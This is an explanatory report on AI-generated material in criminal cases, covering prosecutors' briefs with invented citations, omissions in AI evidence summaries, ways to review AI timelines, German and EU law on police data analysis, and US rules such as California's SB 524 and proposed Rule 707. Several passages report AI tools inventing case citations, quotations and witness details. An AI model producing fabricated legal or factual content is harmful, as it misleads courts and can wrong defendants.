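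In Georgia, a trial judge's order denying Hannah Payne a new trial after her murder conviction contained invented citations. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026) explains that a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, filed a brief citing non-existent cases and then wrote most of the order. Leslie later admitted using AI for both without checking the citations. The Georgia Supreme Court noticed the false citations during the appeal and threw out the order. It also suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*.

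Lawyers can also wrongly believe they have checked something. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026) reports that a federal prosecutor in a North Carolina civil case accidentally overwrote his draft, panicked and had AI rewrite it. He said he filed the new version thinking he had reviewed it. The person suing the government, a retired military lawyer, was the first to spot fabricated quotations in it.

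These cases show that several trained people in a row can miss an invented citation, even though checking one takes a minute. They can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss one, because the number that nobody caught is unknown.

### Why a missing fact is harder to catch

Public defenders told Cheong and colleagues that misleading summaries were harder to detect than wrong citations. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for an invented case by name, and finding nothing is a strong sign that something is wrong. The other side has the same databases and a good reason to look. But a database search won't reveal a fact missing from a prosecutor's evidence summary, and the other side may never see the summary because it may never leave the office.

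Automated checkers also have difficulty detecting missing facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to check AI-written medical notes. The researchers added, altered or removed facts in some notes and measured how well each checker could distinguish them from the unchanged versions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when one had been removed.

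Even the best of them scored only 0.68 at detecting missing facts that were medically critical. Its performance was close to guessing when a note had mentioned a fact twice and the researchers removed one mention. These results suggest that if a police force had a second AI model check the first one's timelines, the second model would catch a good share of the invented facts but few of the omissions.

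*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tries to detect omissions by changing the source instead of searching the summary. Suppose a statement puts a man on the 9:15 train. The software changes the time to 10:40 and measures how much less likely the model would then be to write the same summary. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably left out the time. The method scored 0.83 in the test, compared with 0.64 for the best text-only checker. But somebody still has to choose which fact to test, which is the hard part with a million-page file.

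People who were present can also catch errors from memory, as officers can with police reports. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a paper on language models in policing, gives the example of a draft witness statement that described a woman's height and hair, though nobody had described her in the interview.

### Five ways to arrange the review

The right method depends on the error. The table gives rough times for a timeline of 400 entries, assuming it takes three minutes to open and check each source link. The other times are also assumptions, and actual times will vary with the quality of the recordings.

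| Method | What it can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the key sources before the AI summary | Omissions and slanted wording, in those sources only | 20 sources at 10 minutes: 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Open every source link | Fabrication, wrong attribution and misread times | 400 entries at 3 minutes: 20 hours |
| Add a reviewer who doesn't know the theory of the case | Things the first reviewer wasn't looking for | The same 20 sources: 3 hours 20 minutes |
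| Search for evidence against the theory | Omissions that somebody can anticipate | 10 searches at 15 minutes: 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Plant errors | Nothing directly, but it measures what reviewers miss | 20 errors at 6 minutes: 2 hours |

There is reasonable support for reading the sources before the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less heavily on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The order may not matter much for accuracy, though. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 medical trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *From Text to Trust* (2025) also found no significant difference between presenting an AI's analysis in stages and all at once when people predicted incomes and reoffending. That test varied only how the analysis was presented, so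 it provides little evidence about reading the sources first. A reviewer who has read the key statements can also notice when the AI has left out a fact from them, which rearranging the AI's output would not reveal.

Opening every link is the most thorough way to check what the timeline contains, but it takes twenty hours, half a working week, and is the first check people will skip. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites evidence that web users who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. If only 60 entries matter to the charge, the prosecutor can check those in three hours and test a random sample of the rest, though her theory of the case will influence which 60 she chooses.

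A second reviewer helps most when working separately from the first. If each reviewer catches 70% of the errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91%, because both miss only 9%. The gain will be smaller if the second reviewer knows the theory of the case and sees which entries the first has ticked. Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias* reports that Sunde and Dror recommend telling examiners only what they need for the task. That recommendation fits their results, but their study did not test second reviewers, and no published experiment seems to have tested them on AI timelines.

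Disagreements between the two reviewers show which entries need another look. They would also be common. Before Worledge and colleagues ran their experiment, trained law students labelled the same court files using written guidelines and still disagreed about 12% of the time on whether the evidence supported the last payment date and the claim was in time. The harder problem is finding a reviewer who doesn't already know the theory, because in a rural office with three prosecutors, all of them may know it.

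Searching for contrary evidence takes little effort, and some experimental evidence supports the idea behind it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites Barbara O'Brien's 2009 work on confirmation bias. O'Brien had people read a mock police file. Those who named a suspect partway through were more biased towards that suspect afterwards. Asking them why they might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to name other suspects did not. A prosecutor should therefore start by writing down how her own theory could fail, then search for evidence of each possibility.

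A supervisor can estimate how many errors reviewers catch by planting some. If the supervisor adds 20 false entries to a timeline and the reviewer finds 15, the estimated catch rate is 75%, though with so few planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If the reviewer also finds six real errors, there were probably about eight, so about two probably remain. The supervisor can also delete important entries to test whether the reviewer notices omissions. These tests should be run on a copy of the timeline, because a planted error left in a live case could do serious harm.

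An earlier study by Itiel Dror and other colleagues showed that such tests can be run in real forensic work. They altered computer-ranked lists of possible fingerprint matches and slipped them into the normal casework of 23 examiners. The examiners were more likely to falsely match a print near the top of the list. A test like this can show how the software influences reviewers, as well as how many errors they miss.

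### What prosecutors ask of the reviewer

Prosecutors' instructions since these failures have mostly been about citations. Davis Vanguard's *California Prosecutors’ AI Mistakes Raise Concerns about Due Process Rights* (2025) reports that the Nevada County district attorney reminded his lawyers to verify every legal citation independently and not to rely on AI-generated material. His office also held training and switched to an AI product from an established legal research service. The CPS reminded lawyers in its extradition unit of their duty to make sure written submissions are accurate, and reviewed its internal processes.

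Cheong and colleagues object to rules that just tell lawyers to check everything, because verifying an evidence summary has no clear end point, unlike checking the citations in a brief. Salt Lake County's practice of watching each flagged moment gives reviewers a clearer task, but it covers only what the software flagged.

The reviewer should also keep the uncorrected draft. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* argues that if an officer corrects a made-up detail in an AI-drafted witness statement, the faulty draft still belongs on the schedule of unused material. The defence can then ask what else the tool got wrong. An office that saves only the corrected version loses its best record of how often its software makes errors.

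Defense lawyers and judges may not catch the errors that prosecutors miss. Kjoller's lawyers argued that neither the public defender nor the trial judges had the resources to check every case cited in every prosecution filing. The public defender's budget was less than half the district attorney's, according to the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*.

### Unaided reviewers also miss things

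The strongest argument for using AI anyway is that people make plenty of mistakes without it. Court lawyers in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each default judgment request. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to stop the judgment.

The students did better than the court even without AI, but they had more time and an explicit checklist. Unaided students still missed three of 11 defects that should have stopped a judgment and seven of 18 that should have reduced the amount. Students with the tool missed two of the first kind and one of the second. They did no better on defects in the debtor's address, where unaided students caught 13 of 19 and those with the tool caught 12. These numbers are small, but they are no reason to think that banning the tool would protect debtors.

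Human review can also make good output worse. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors without it, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Some of the doctors had presumably rejected correct advice. A prosecutor could similarly delete a true timeline entry because it doesn't fit her theory, which is one reason to record who removed what.

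Software repeats its mistakes, so an office that makes fewer errors with it isn't necessarily better off. A tired paralegal may skip a short phone call in one case, but a tool that tends to leave out short calls will do so in every case in the county. Reviewers who have come to trust the tool will have little reason to look for the missing calls.

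## German and EU law on automated police analysis

In Germany, the main legal dispute is whether police may search across their databases at all. In 2017, the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and named it hessenDATA. It regularly copies data from three police databases, which hold law-enforcement records, the files for managing every police case, and information kept for future investigations. Officers can also search phone extractions, call records, and "radio cell queries", the German equivalent of tower dumps.

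By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. These figures come from *Automated data analysis*, the 16 February 2023 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg.

The Hesse and Hamburg laws both let police analyse stored data to prevent serious crimes, even when no specific danger existed yet. The court held that this threshold was too low. Hamburg had never used its power and lost it immediately. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 yearly cases relied on this power, and the state could keep using it under strict conditions until the end of September 2023. The other 2,000 relied on a separate power to avert existing dangers, which the court left in place because the complainants hadn't properly challenged it.

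### Why joining lawful data needs its own justification

Police need further permission to search the data in hessenDATA, even though they obtained it lawfully. This is because the German constitution protects "informational self-determination", roughly a person's right to control how others use data about them. The purpose for which police collected the data therefore limits how they can use it. They can reuse it for the same task and to protect the same interests. They can reuse it for a new purpose only if the constitution would let them collect it again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. For example, police can't use a phone tap from a murder case to find a shoplifter, because they couldn't tap a phone to investigate shoplifting.

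The court thought this rule might not be enough for software. The rule dates from a time when people read and linked the files, so how much they could learn depended on how much they could read. The court accepted that removing that limit is a legitimate aim. But doing so can give police information about someone that they couldn't have obtained from the individual files, and the court treated this as a separate interference with the person's rights that needs its own justification.

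Suppose a woman reports a burglary and gives police her phone number. A month later, her phone appears in a radio cell query near a robbery because she works across the street. Her number is also in a suspect's seized phone because he once fixed her boiler. Each record means little alone, but a platform that joins them links her to both a suspect and the area of the robbery. Police may start investigating her, although all she did to attract their attention was report a crime.

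### What makes the interference more or less serious

The court requires police to have a stronger reason for using software that can reveal more about people. Its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), describes roughly three levels.

| What the law lets the software do | What police need before using it |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles, or expose uninvolved people to investigation | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally important |
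| Produce more limited new information | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or possibly a lower threshold if the interest is especially weighty |
| Find only what officers could realistically have found by hand, but faster | Respect for the data's original purpose may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts that point to a threat, even if police can't yet predict exactly how events will unfold. A general expectation that crimes will happen is not enough.

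Lawmakers can make the interference less serious by excluding social media data, biometric data and intelligence-service material, or by restricting the analysis to suspects and their close contacts. They can also set deletion dates and require officers to add files by hand for each analysis. Even a search through many people's data is less serious if it takes seconds and has no consequences for anyone who doesn't match.

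The seriousness of the interference also depends on the method. A simple search for a known person is the least serious. The interference is more serious if the software looks for statistical oddities without starting from known facts, and especially serious if it rates how dangerous someone is. The court also took into account the risk of errors and discrimination, and the difficulty of retracing how the software made a connection. It allowed police to use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, because such systems can become very hard to scrutinise.

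The laws of Hesse and Hamburg had almost no limits of this kind. Hesse said its officers always started from an actual or suspected crime, then asked whether similar crimes were likely. But the court judged the law by what it permitted, which included data mining with AI, even though the technology for unlimited analysis wasn't yet available. Hamburg had replaced "analysis" with "interpretation" to rule out self-learning software, but the court found the new word too vague to do so.

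Parliament must set the basic limits on data and methods itself. It can leave technical details to the authorities, but must require them to document and publish their rules so that data-protection officers can check compliance. During the interim period, police officers in Hesse also had to explain in writing, for each analysis, why the conditions were met and why the data was suitable. If an officer wrote this explanation before the search, it would help a defence lawyer by showing what police suspected before they saw the results.

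A tool that builds a timeline from one case file is probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since investigators have always done this by hand. This argument weakens as the file grows. No officer could realistically read a million messages, and software that turns them into a record of someone's movements and friendships produces the kind of profile that worried the court.

### German laws and bills since the judgment

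Germany's states write most of the law on preventing crime, and many have since passed or drafted rules on automated analysis. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised on the day of the judgment to create a legal basis for his state's system, VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). VeRA and North Rhine-Westphalia's system, DAR, also run on Palantir software, according to a Bundestag paper. Denmark's police have a Palantir system called POL-INTEL, but Switzerland turned the company down after a risk assessment.

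Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir before it had a law that allowed police to use its software. The state parliament, the Landtag, says officials had at least started drafting the law before the signing. Members of the Green party voted overwhelmingly in 2026 to cancel the contract, but the state's Green premier, Cem Özdemir, kept it.

According to the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Saxony and Berlin have passed police laws with new surveillance powers, and Thuringia has a draft. In Saxony-Anhalt, experts criticised a bill for ignoring the constitutional court's requirements, but the parliament's interior committee approved it unchanged. In *KI für alle*, a critical overview of the new laws, Jennissen (2026) counts only Saarland, Bremen and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern as exceptions to the broad political agreement on expanding police use of AI.

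Several of these laws face challenges:

- **Hesse:** A complaint against the reformed law, case 1 BvR 1557/24, is before the constitutional court. In March 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, sent the court a statement by Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, which covers vague rules, auditing and dependence on the supplier.
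- **Bavaria:** The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil-liberties group, has filed a constitutional complaint over VeRA. It argues that the laws passed since 2023 in Hesse, Bavaria and elsewhere still fall short of the court's requirements.
- **Berlin:** The Left and the Greens have asked the state's own constitutional court to review the new police law, including its rules on data analysis and on training AI with police data.

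North Rhine-Westphalia's data-protection commissioner also doubts that her state's rules are lawful.

The federal parliament makes the law on prosecuting crime, so its plans matter more for evidence in court. On 8 July 2026 the Bundestag debated a bill to add section 98e to the Code of Criminal Procedure and sent it to committee, as reported in the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). The new section would let investigators search across police databases that are now separate, including data collected to prevent crime. The government reads the 2023 judgment as requiring an explicit legal basis for such searches. Companion bills would give similar powers to the federal police forces. All the bills were still proposals in early September.

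Under section 98e, police would need to suspect an offence on the list of those for which phone tapping is also permitted, and the offence would have to be serious in the particular case. An officer would have to start each analysis by hand for a specific reason. The platform could not connect directly to the internet or to registers held by other authorities. Nobody could base a decision with serious consequences for someone only on the automated result.

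Requiring suspicion of a specific crime largely fixes the fault that the court found in Hesse and Hamburg, but the list of offences may not be narrow enough. For Hesse's interim period, the court required a shorter list of particularly serious crimes and excluded data from phone taps and undercover work, though it said these conditions were not binding on the new law. The Bundestag's summary of section 98e mentions no such exclusion.

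The reformed Federal Police Act, which is separate from the bills, took effect on 28 October 2026. It lets the Federal Police use software for pattern recognition and live facial recognition on video, according to CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026).

### The case for police platforms and the case against

Hesse justified its law partly by pointing to the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that killed ten people between 2000 and 2007. The murders had exposed how poorly information moved between police systems, and the state argued that police would miss valuable warnings without a shared platform. Such a platform might have helped, but investigators spent years suspecting the victims' relatives and associates, and the results of their searches could easily have supported that theory.

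The federal government argues that investigators must now check a name against many databases one at a time, which takes staff and risks copying errors and lost information. This is easier to believe than the claim by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, that his company's software helped prevent several major terrorist attacks in Germany. A parliamentary paper from the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) cites the interview in which he said this. The claim comes from the vendor, and assessing it would require knowing which attacks Karp meant and what police already knew.

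Critics worry most about people who are not suspects. "People end up in police databases quite quickly," Franziska Görlitz of the GFF says in heise online's *Police Data Analysis*, and these people include witnesses. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently combining their records is a serious interference even before anyone analyses them. The current laws set neither storage periods nor thresholds for what goes into the pool, which he considers enough to make them unconstitutional. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the federal bills leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

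Lawmakers could address some of these objections without giving up the platforms. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) point out that the constitutional court explained in detail how to make the interference less serious, above all through the choice of data. They find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of this guidance. Excluding data on witnesses and victims by default would protect most of the people Görlitz has in mind, but police would lose some leads, since a witness occasionally turns out to be the culprit.

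Replacing Palantir with a European supplier would reduce the risk of foreign access to the data, and a check of the source code can look for backdoors. But a German product that searched the same records by the same methods would build the same profiles. The Greens in North Rhine-Westphalia voted unanimously against Palantir but had few objections to automated analysis itself.

### Which tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

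The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to all these suppliers. It sorts AI systems by their intended use and sets the most detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones. Its definition of law enforcement authorities includes prosecutors. Annex III lists these high-risk uses for them, as far as other law permits the use at all:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
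- evaluating the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution
- assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or assessing their personality or past criminal behaviour
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

The Act bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality.

Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, says that police data-analysis tools regularly count as high-risk. That seems right for platforms like hessenDATA, which can combine information about a person from many sources. Timeline and summary tools are harder to classify because the list of high-risk uses doesn't mention them, and arranging evidence by date is different from evaluating its reliability.

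A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to people's rights, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The Act's introductory recitals give indexing, searching, processing text and speech, and linking data as examples, which cover most of what a timeline tool does. But these examples rest on the assumption that such work has very little effect on the later assessment, which is hard to apply to a summary that a prosecutor reads instead of listening to 600 jail calls.

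The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour, location or movements. This could cover some timelines built from phone data. The most likely results are these, though no court has settled them:

| What the tool does | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Transcribes calls or puts dated events in order, with source links | Not high-risk |
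| Summarises the evidence for a charging decision | Disputed; depends on whether the summary evaluates evidence and how much it influences the decision |
| Says which of two witnesses is more believable | High-risk |
| Works out a suspect's habits and movements from phone data | Probably high-risk, with no exception |

The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's instructions and advertising. TimePilot's demonstration, in which the software explains why a suspect's travel is "particularly significant", would make it harder for the supplier to claim in Europe that the product only sorts files. A supplier that relies on the exception must document its reasons before selling the product.

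Prosecutors can also change a system's classification by how they use it. If an office buys a general chatbot and uses it to judge whether witnesses are reliable, the EU AI Act may treat the office as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a manufacturer, which few prosecutors' offices could meet.

Another entry in Annex III covers systems that help a "judicial authority" research and interpret facts and law. Prosecutors belong to the judiciary in some countries, such as Italy. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German prosecutors were not a judicial authority for issuing European arrest warrants, because ministers could give them instructions. If courts read the AI Act in the same way, a summary tool might be high-risk when an Italian prosecutor uses it but not when a German one does.

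### What a prosecutor's office would have to do

The Act divides the duties for a high-risk tool between the provider, usually the company that makes it, and the deployer, here the prosecutor's office.

**Logging.** The provider must build the tool to record events automatically. The office must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That minimum is too short for many criminal cases, where an appeal may come years later, so the office should keep the logs as long as the case file. The Act lists exact minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems, so the office's contract for a timeline tool should require a full audit log that records the model version.

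**Human oversight.** Under the AI Act, the provider must design the tool so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and reject its output. The office must choose reviewers with the right training and authority, and support them. Experiments give little reason to think that awareness of the bias is enough to prevent it, so the office would also need to give reviewers time to open the original evidence. The Act requires a second person to confirm results only for certain biometric identification systems.

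**Accuracy.** A high-risk tool must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. There is no minimum score. A company could state the share of correct entries but give no figure for omissions, so an office should also ask for the tool's recall. German prosecutors have another reason to ask, because their code of procedure requires them to investigate evidence in the suspect's favour.

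The office must also follow the tool's instructions, monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative enough for the purpose. An office that loads only the witness statements chosen by the prosecution would struggle to meet this requirement. As a public body, the office must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the tool.

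The prosecutor's office must also register its use of the tool, but in a non-public section of the EU database for law enforcement, so a defence lawyer couldn't look it up. The AI Act also lets people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them. A decision to charge someone would probably qualify, though other laws can restrict this right. To use it, the suspect would have to know or guess that the prosecutor had used AI.

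### The rules until December 2027

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply. An office that buys a tool in 2026 may therefore use it for years before the high-risk duties apply to it. The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling has applied since February 2025.

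In the meantime, agencies must follow the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement, as written into each country's law. As far as possible, they must distinguish suspects from victims and witnesses, and facts from personal assessments. A timeline that doesn't mark which entries are guesses makes the second distinction poorly. Agencies must also assess the risks of a new technology before using it if it is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights.

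The directive forbids decisions that seriously affect someone and are based only on automated processing, unless a law allows them and provides safeguards. A prosecutor who reads a summary and then signs a charge would normally fall outside this ban. But in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That case concerned the EU's general data-protection law, which has a similar ban. The same reasoning might apply to a prosecutor who charges people whenever the software recommends it.

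The directive also already requires automated police systems to log when someone consults, changes, combines or deletes personal data. Logs of consultations must make it possible to establish the time, the reason and, as far as possible, the person's identity. The directive allows the use of these logs in criminal proceedings, so a defence lawyer who suspects that police found her client through a platform has a good reason to request them. The logs may show that an officer combined two databases and when, but they need not include the software's output.

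## Rules for AI-made case material in the United States and New South Wales

American lawmakers have written much narrower rules than the EU's. California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, covers police reports written with the help of AI. A proposed federal rule of evidence would cover AI output offered at trial. In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has told lawyers which documents they may prepare with generative AI, and its rule is the only one of the three that mentions chronologies.

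### Police reports in California

SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, requires every police agency to have a policy on official reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. Each of these reports must name the AI programs used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

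The agency must keep the first draft, as the software alone produced it, for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio used for the report. The trail doesn't have to include the instructions given to the software or the model version. The original bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), would also have required the trail to name anyone who changed the report, but legislators dropped that requirement. A defence lawyer who gets both the draft and the final report can therefore see that a sentence was removed, but may not be able to find out who removed it.

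The requirement to keep the draft is still the most useful part of the law. EFF reported in 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to store its original drafts. If the software wrongly writes that a suspect reached for his waistband and the officer deletes the line, the draft may be the only evidence of the software's mistake.

The law is weaker on the material used to produce the draft. SB 524 requires agencies to identify that material but not to keep it. In the Arizona drink-driving case, Commissioner Fenzel wanted the trooper's own account to compare with the finished statement. A Californian judge could ask for the software's first draft but might still have no copy of what the officer told the software.

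Under California's SB 524, an AI-written draft doesn't count as an officer's statement. This is fair to the officer, who shouldn't have to answer for a sentence that software wrote. But the state's discovery law requires prosecutors to hand over their witnesses' statements, so the defence loses one of the easier ways to get the draft when it isn't classed as a statement. SB 524 requires agencies only to keep the draft. It sets no penalty for breaking the rules and doesn't tell judges to exclude a report that lacks the notice.

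### Whether SB 524 covers a timeline

An evidence timeline or summary usually falls outside SB 524. The law first defines AI broadly, but the next sentence applies that definition to software that drafts police report narratives from body-worn or in-car camera footage, or from an officer's dictation. A tool that arranges jail calls and phone records doesn't draft these narratives. AW Attorneys' guide, *SB 524*, also says the law doesn't apply to every use of AI.

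A defence lawyer could argue that the second sentence only gives examples. The bill's history makes that argument hard to win, because *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes the technology at issue as software that turns body-camera audio into the first draft of a report.

When an officer pastes AI text into a signed report, the law applies if the software generated the text from body-camera footage, but probably not if it generated the text from 600 jail calls. This distinction is rather arbitrary, because text based on the calls is at least as likely to leave something out. A district attorney's office probably counts as a law enforcement agency, since its investigators are peace officers, but the law's definition of AI excludes most of the timelines the office makes.

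The reasons for the law apply to timelines too. A California Legislature analysis says the bill was meant to inform prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts when they are relying on AI-written reports. It criticises police for keeping their use of Draft One largely secret, and warns that AI reports may miss important information. Prosecutors also don't have to disclose their use of TimePilot.

### Utah's law and King County's refusal

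Utah's law covers more documents but requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer in any "written police report or other law enforcement record" made wholly or partly with generative AI, and the author must certify that they have read and reviewed the document for accuracy. The law doesn't define "law enforcement record", but a timeline that a detective makes with a language model and saves in the case file seems to qualify. A prosecutor's timeline is less certain to qualify because the law is aimed at police agencies.

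Utah doesn't require police to keep the first draft or an audit trail, so a defence lawyer can learn from the disclaimer that AI was involved but can't see which entries the author corrected. The law also doesn't cover older software that ranks documents or counts phone calls if it doesn't create content. A later bill, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 205*, proposed extending the disclaimer to other AI technology.

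The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in September 2024 that it would not accept narratives written with AI for the time being. The office had seen an otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. It worried that officers would miss small errors like this one and certify the reports under penalty of perjury.

That fits the evidence on automation bias, and refusing the reports means prosecutors don't have to decide how much checking is enough. But prosecutors can refuse only the reports they know were made with AI. An officer who uses a chatbot on a personal phone and doesn't disclose it would get past the ban, as the West Midlands employee got past a rule against Copilot. The refusal also covers only what police send in, not software that prosecutors themselves use on the evidence.

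### The reliability test in proposed Rule 707

Federal judges already check the reliability of expert testimony. Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

- it will help the judge or jury
- it rests on enough facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it applies those methods reliably to the facts of the case

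Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same conditions to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules for the federal courts, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program but doesn't know how it works. A party can also offer computer output with a certificate that it is authentic, but the certificate doesn't show that the output is correct.

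The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Bellin would treat AI statements as hearsay, which witnesses usually can't repeat in court. The committee thinks that hearsay rules fit badly, because their remedy is to bring in the original speaker for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin replies that the hearsay exceptions would still give judges a good way to decide which AI evidence to admit.

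In the invented case of the doorbell and the phone, the fourth condition would matter most, because a tool that is very good at extracting times from records in general could still produce a false order of events if nobody had checked the doorbell's clock.

National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the version published in 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. The exemption makes sense for a scale, which anyone can check with a known weight. It is harder to say whether a breath-alcohol machine is a simple instrument.

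In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only "a product of artificial intelligence". The new draft replaces the exemption for instruments with one for facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The side offering the evidence must also give the other side reasonable notice.

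The committee's explanatory note suggests that judges ask whether anyone has tested the system in conditions similar to those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, what records it keeps, and whether someone could reproduce its output. Few timeline tools would do well on these questions today, since the published tests used much simpler material than a police file.

National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) expects hearings under the rule to require error rates and details of training data that companies are reluctant to reveal. Some vendors may refuse to provide them. Cybercheck's secrecy caused the same problem, but its founder testified as an expert, so a federal court would not have needed Rule 707 for his testimony.

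### The comments and the delay

Supporters of the rule included the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which told the committee that AI output was already reaching criminal cases without experts. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage people to do without experts. Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions".

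Others saw no existing problem for a rule to solve. In hearing testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness said he or she had searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI conclusion without an expert. That is a reason to draft a rule slowly, but published decisions are a poor guide to how often such evidence is offered. Most criminal cases end in a plea, and judges rarely write opinions about admitting AI output that nobody objects to.

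Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, covers any computer printout. The American Association for Justice, a bar association, feared that the rule would make it harder to use ordinary surveillance footage and location data. This seems overstated for raw footage, since the rule applies only to material that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The worry about location data is more reasonable, because working out where a phone was from network records often takes an expert.

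Another objection was that requiring experts would cost a public defender more, relative to her budget, than it would cost the Justice Department, and that the requirement would also apply to AI evidence she wanted to use herself. But without the requirement, she might have to hire her own expert to challenge a prosecution printout that no one had shown to be reliable.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule, with the Justice Department casting the only vote against. A year later, the committee decided to consult technical experts before sending the new draft out for comment. Those experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026 and struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

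The draft's definition shows why this is difficult. It covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which would include quite simple statistical software. It is debatable whether a chronology is any of these, even if the model that wrote it works by predicting words.

The committee is still studying the revised text of the federal proposal. Bellin's abstract says that the proposal did not survive the comment period, but that is true only of the 2025 text. The revised text may not get much further. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, which means the second half of 2029 at the earliest.

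### What Rule 707 would miss

Rule 707 would not have affected the South Carolina jail-call case, even if the state had adopted it. The defendant pleaded guilty, and at a trial prosecutors would have played the recordings rather than offered any AI output.

The federal rules of evidence also mostly don't apply when a judge issues a warrant, decides on bail or passes sentence, or when a grand jury decides whether to charge someone. A detective could therefore put an AI tool's conclusion in a warrant application without meeting Rule 707. The rule would depend on someone acknowledging that the evidence came from AI. If a prosecutor had an analyst retype the software's timeline and present it as her own work, the defence would have to discover this before it could ask for a reliability hearing.

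### What New South Wales allows and forbids

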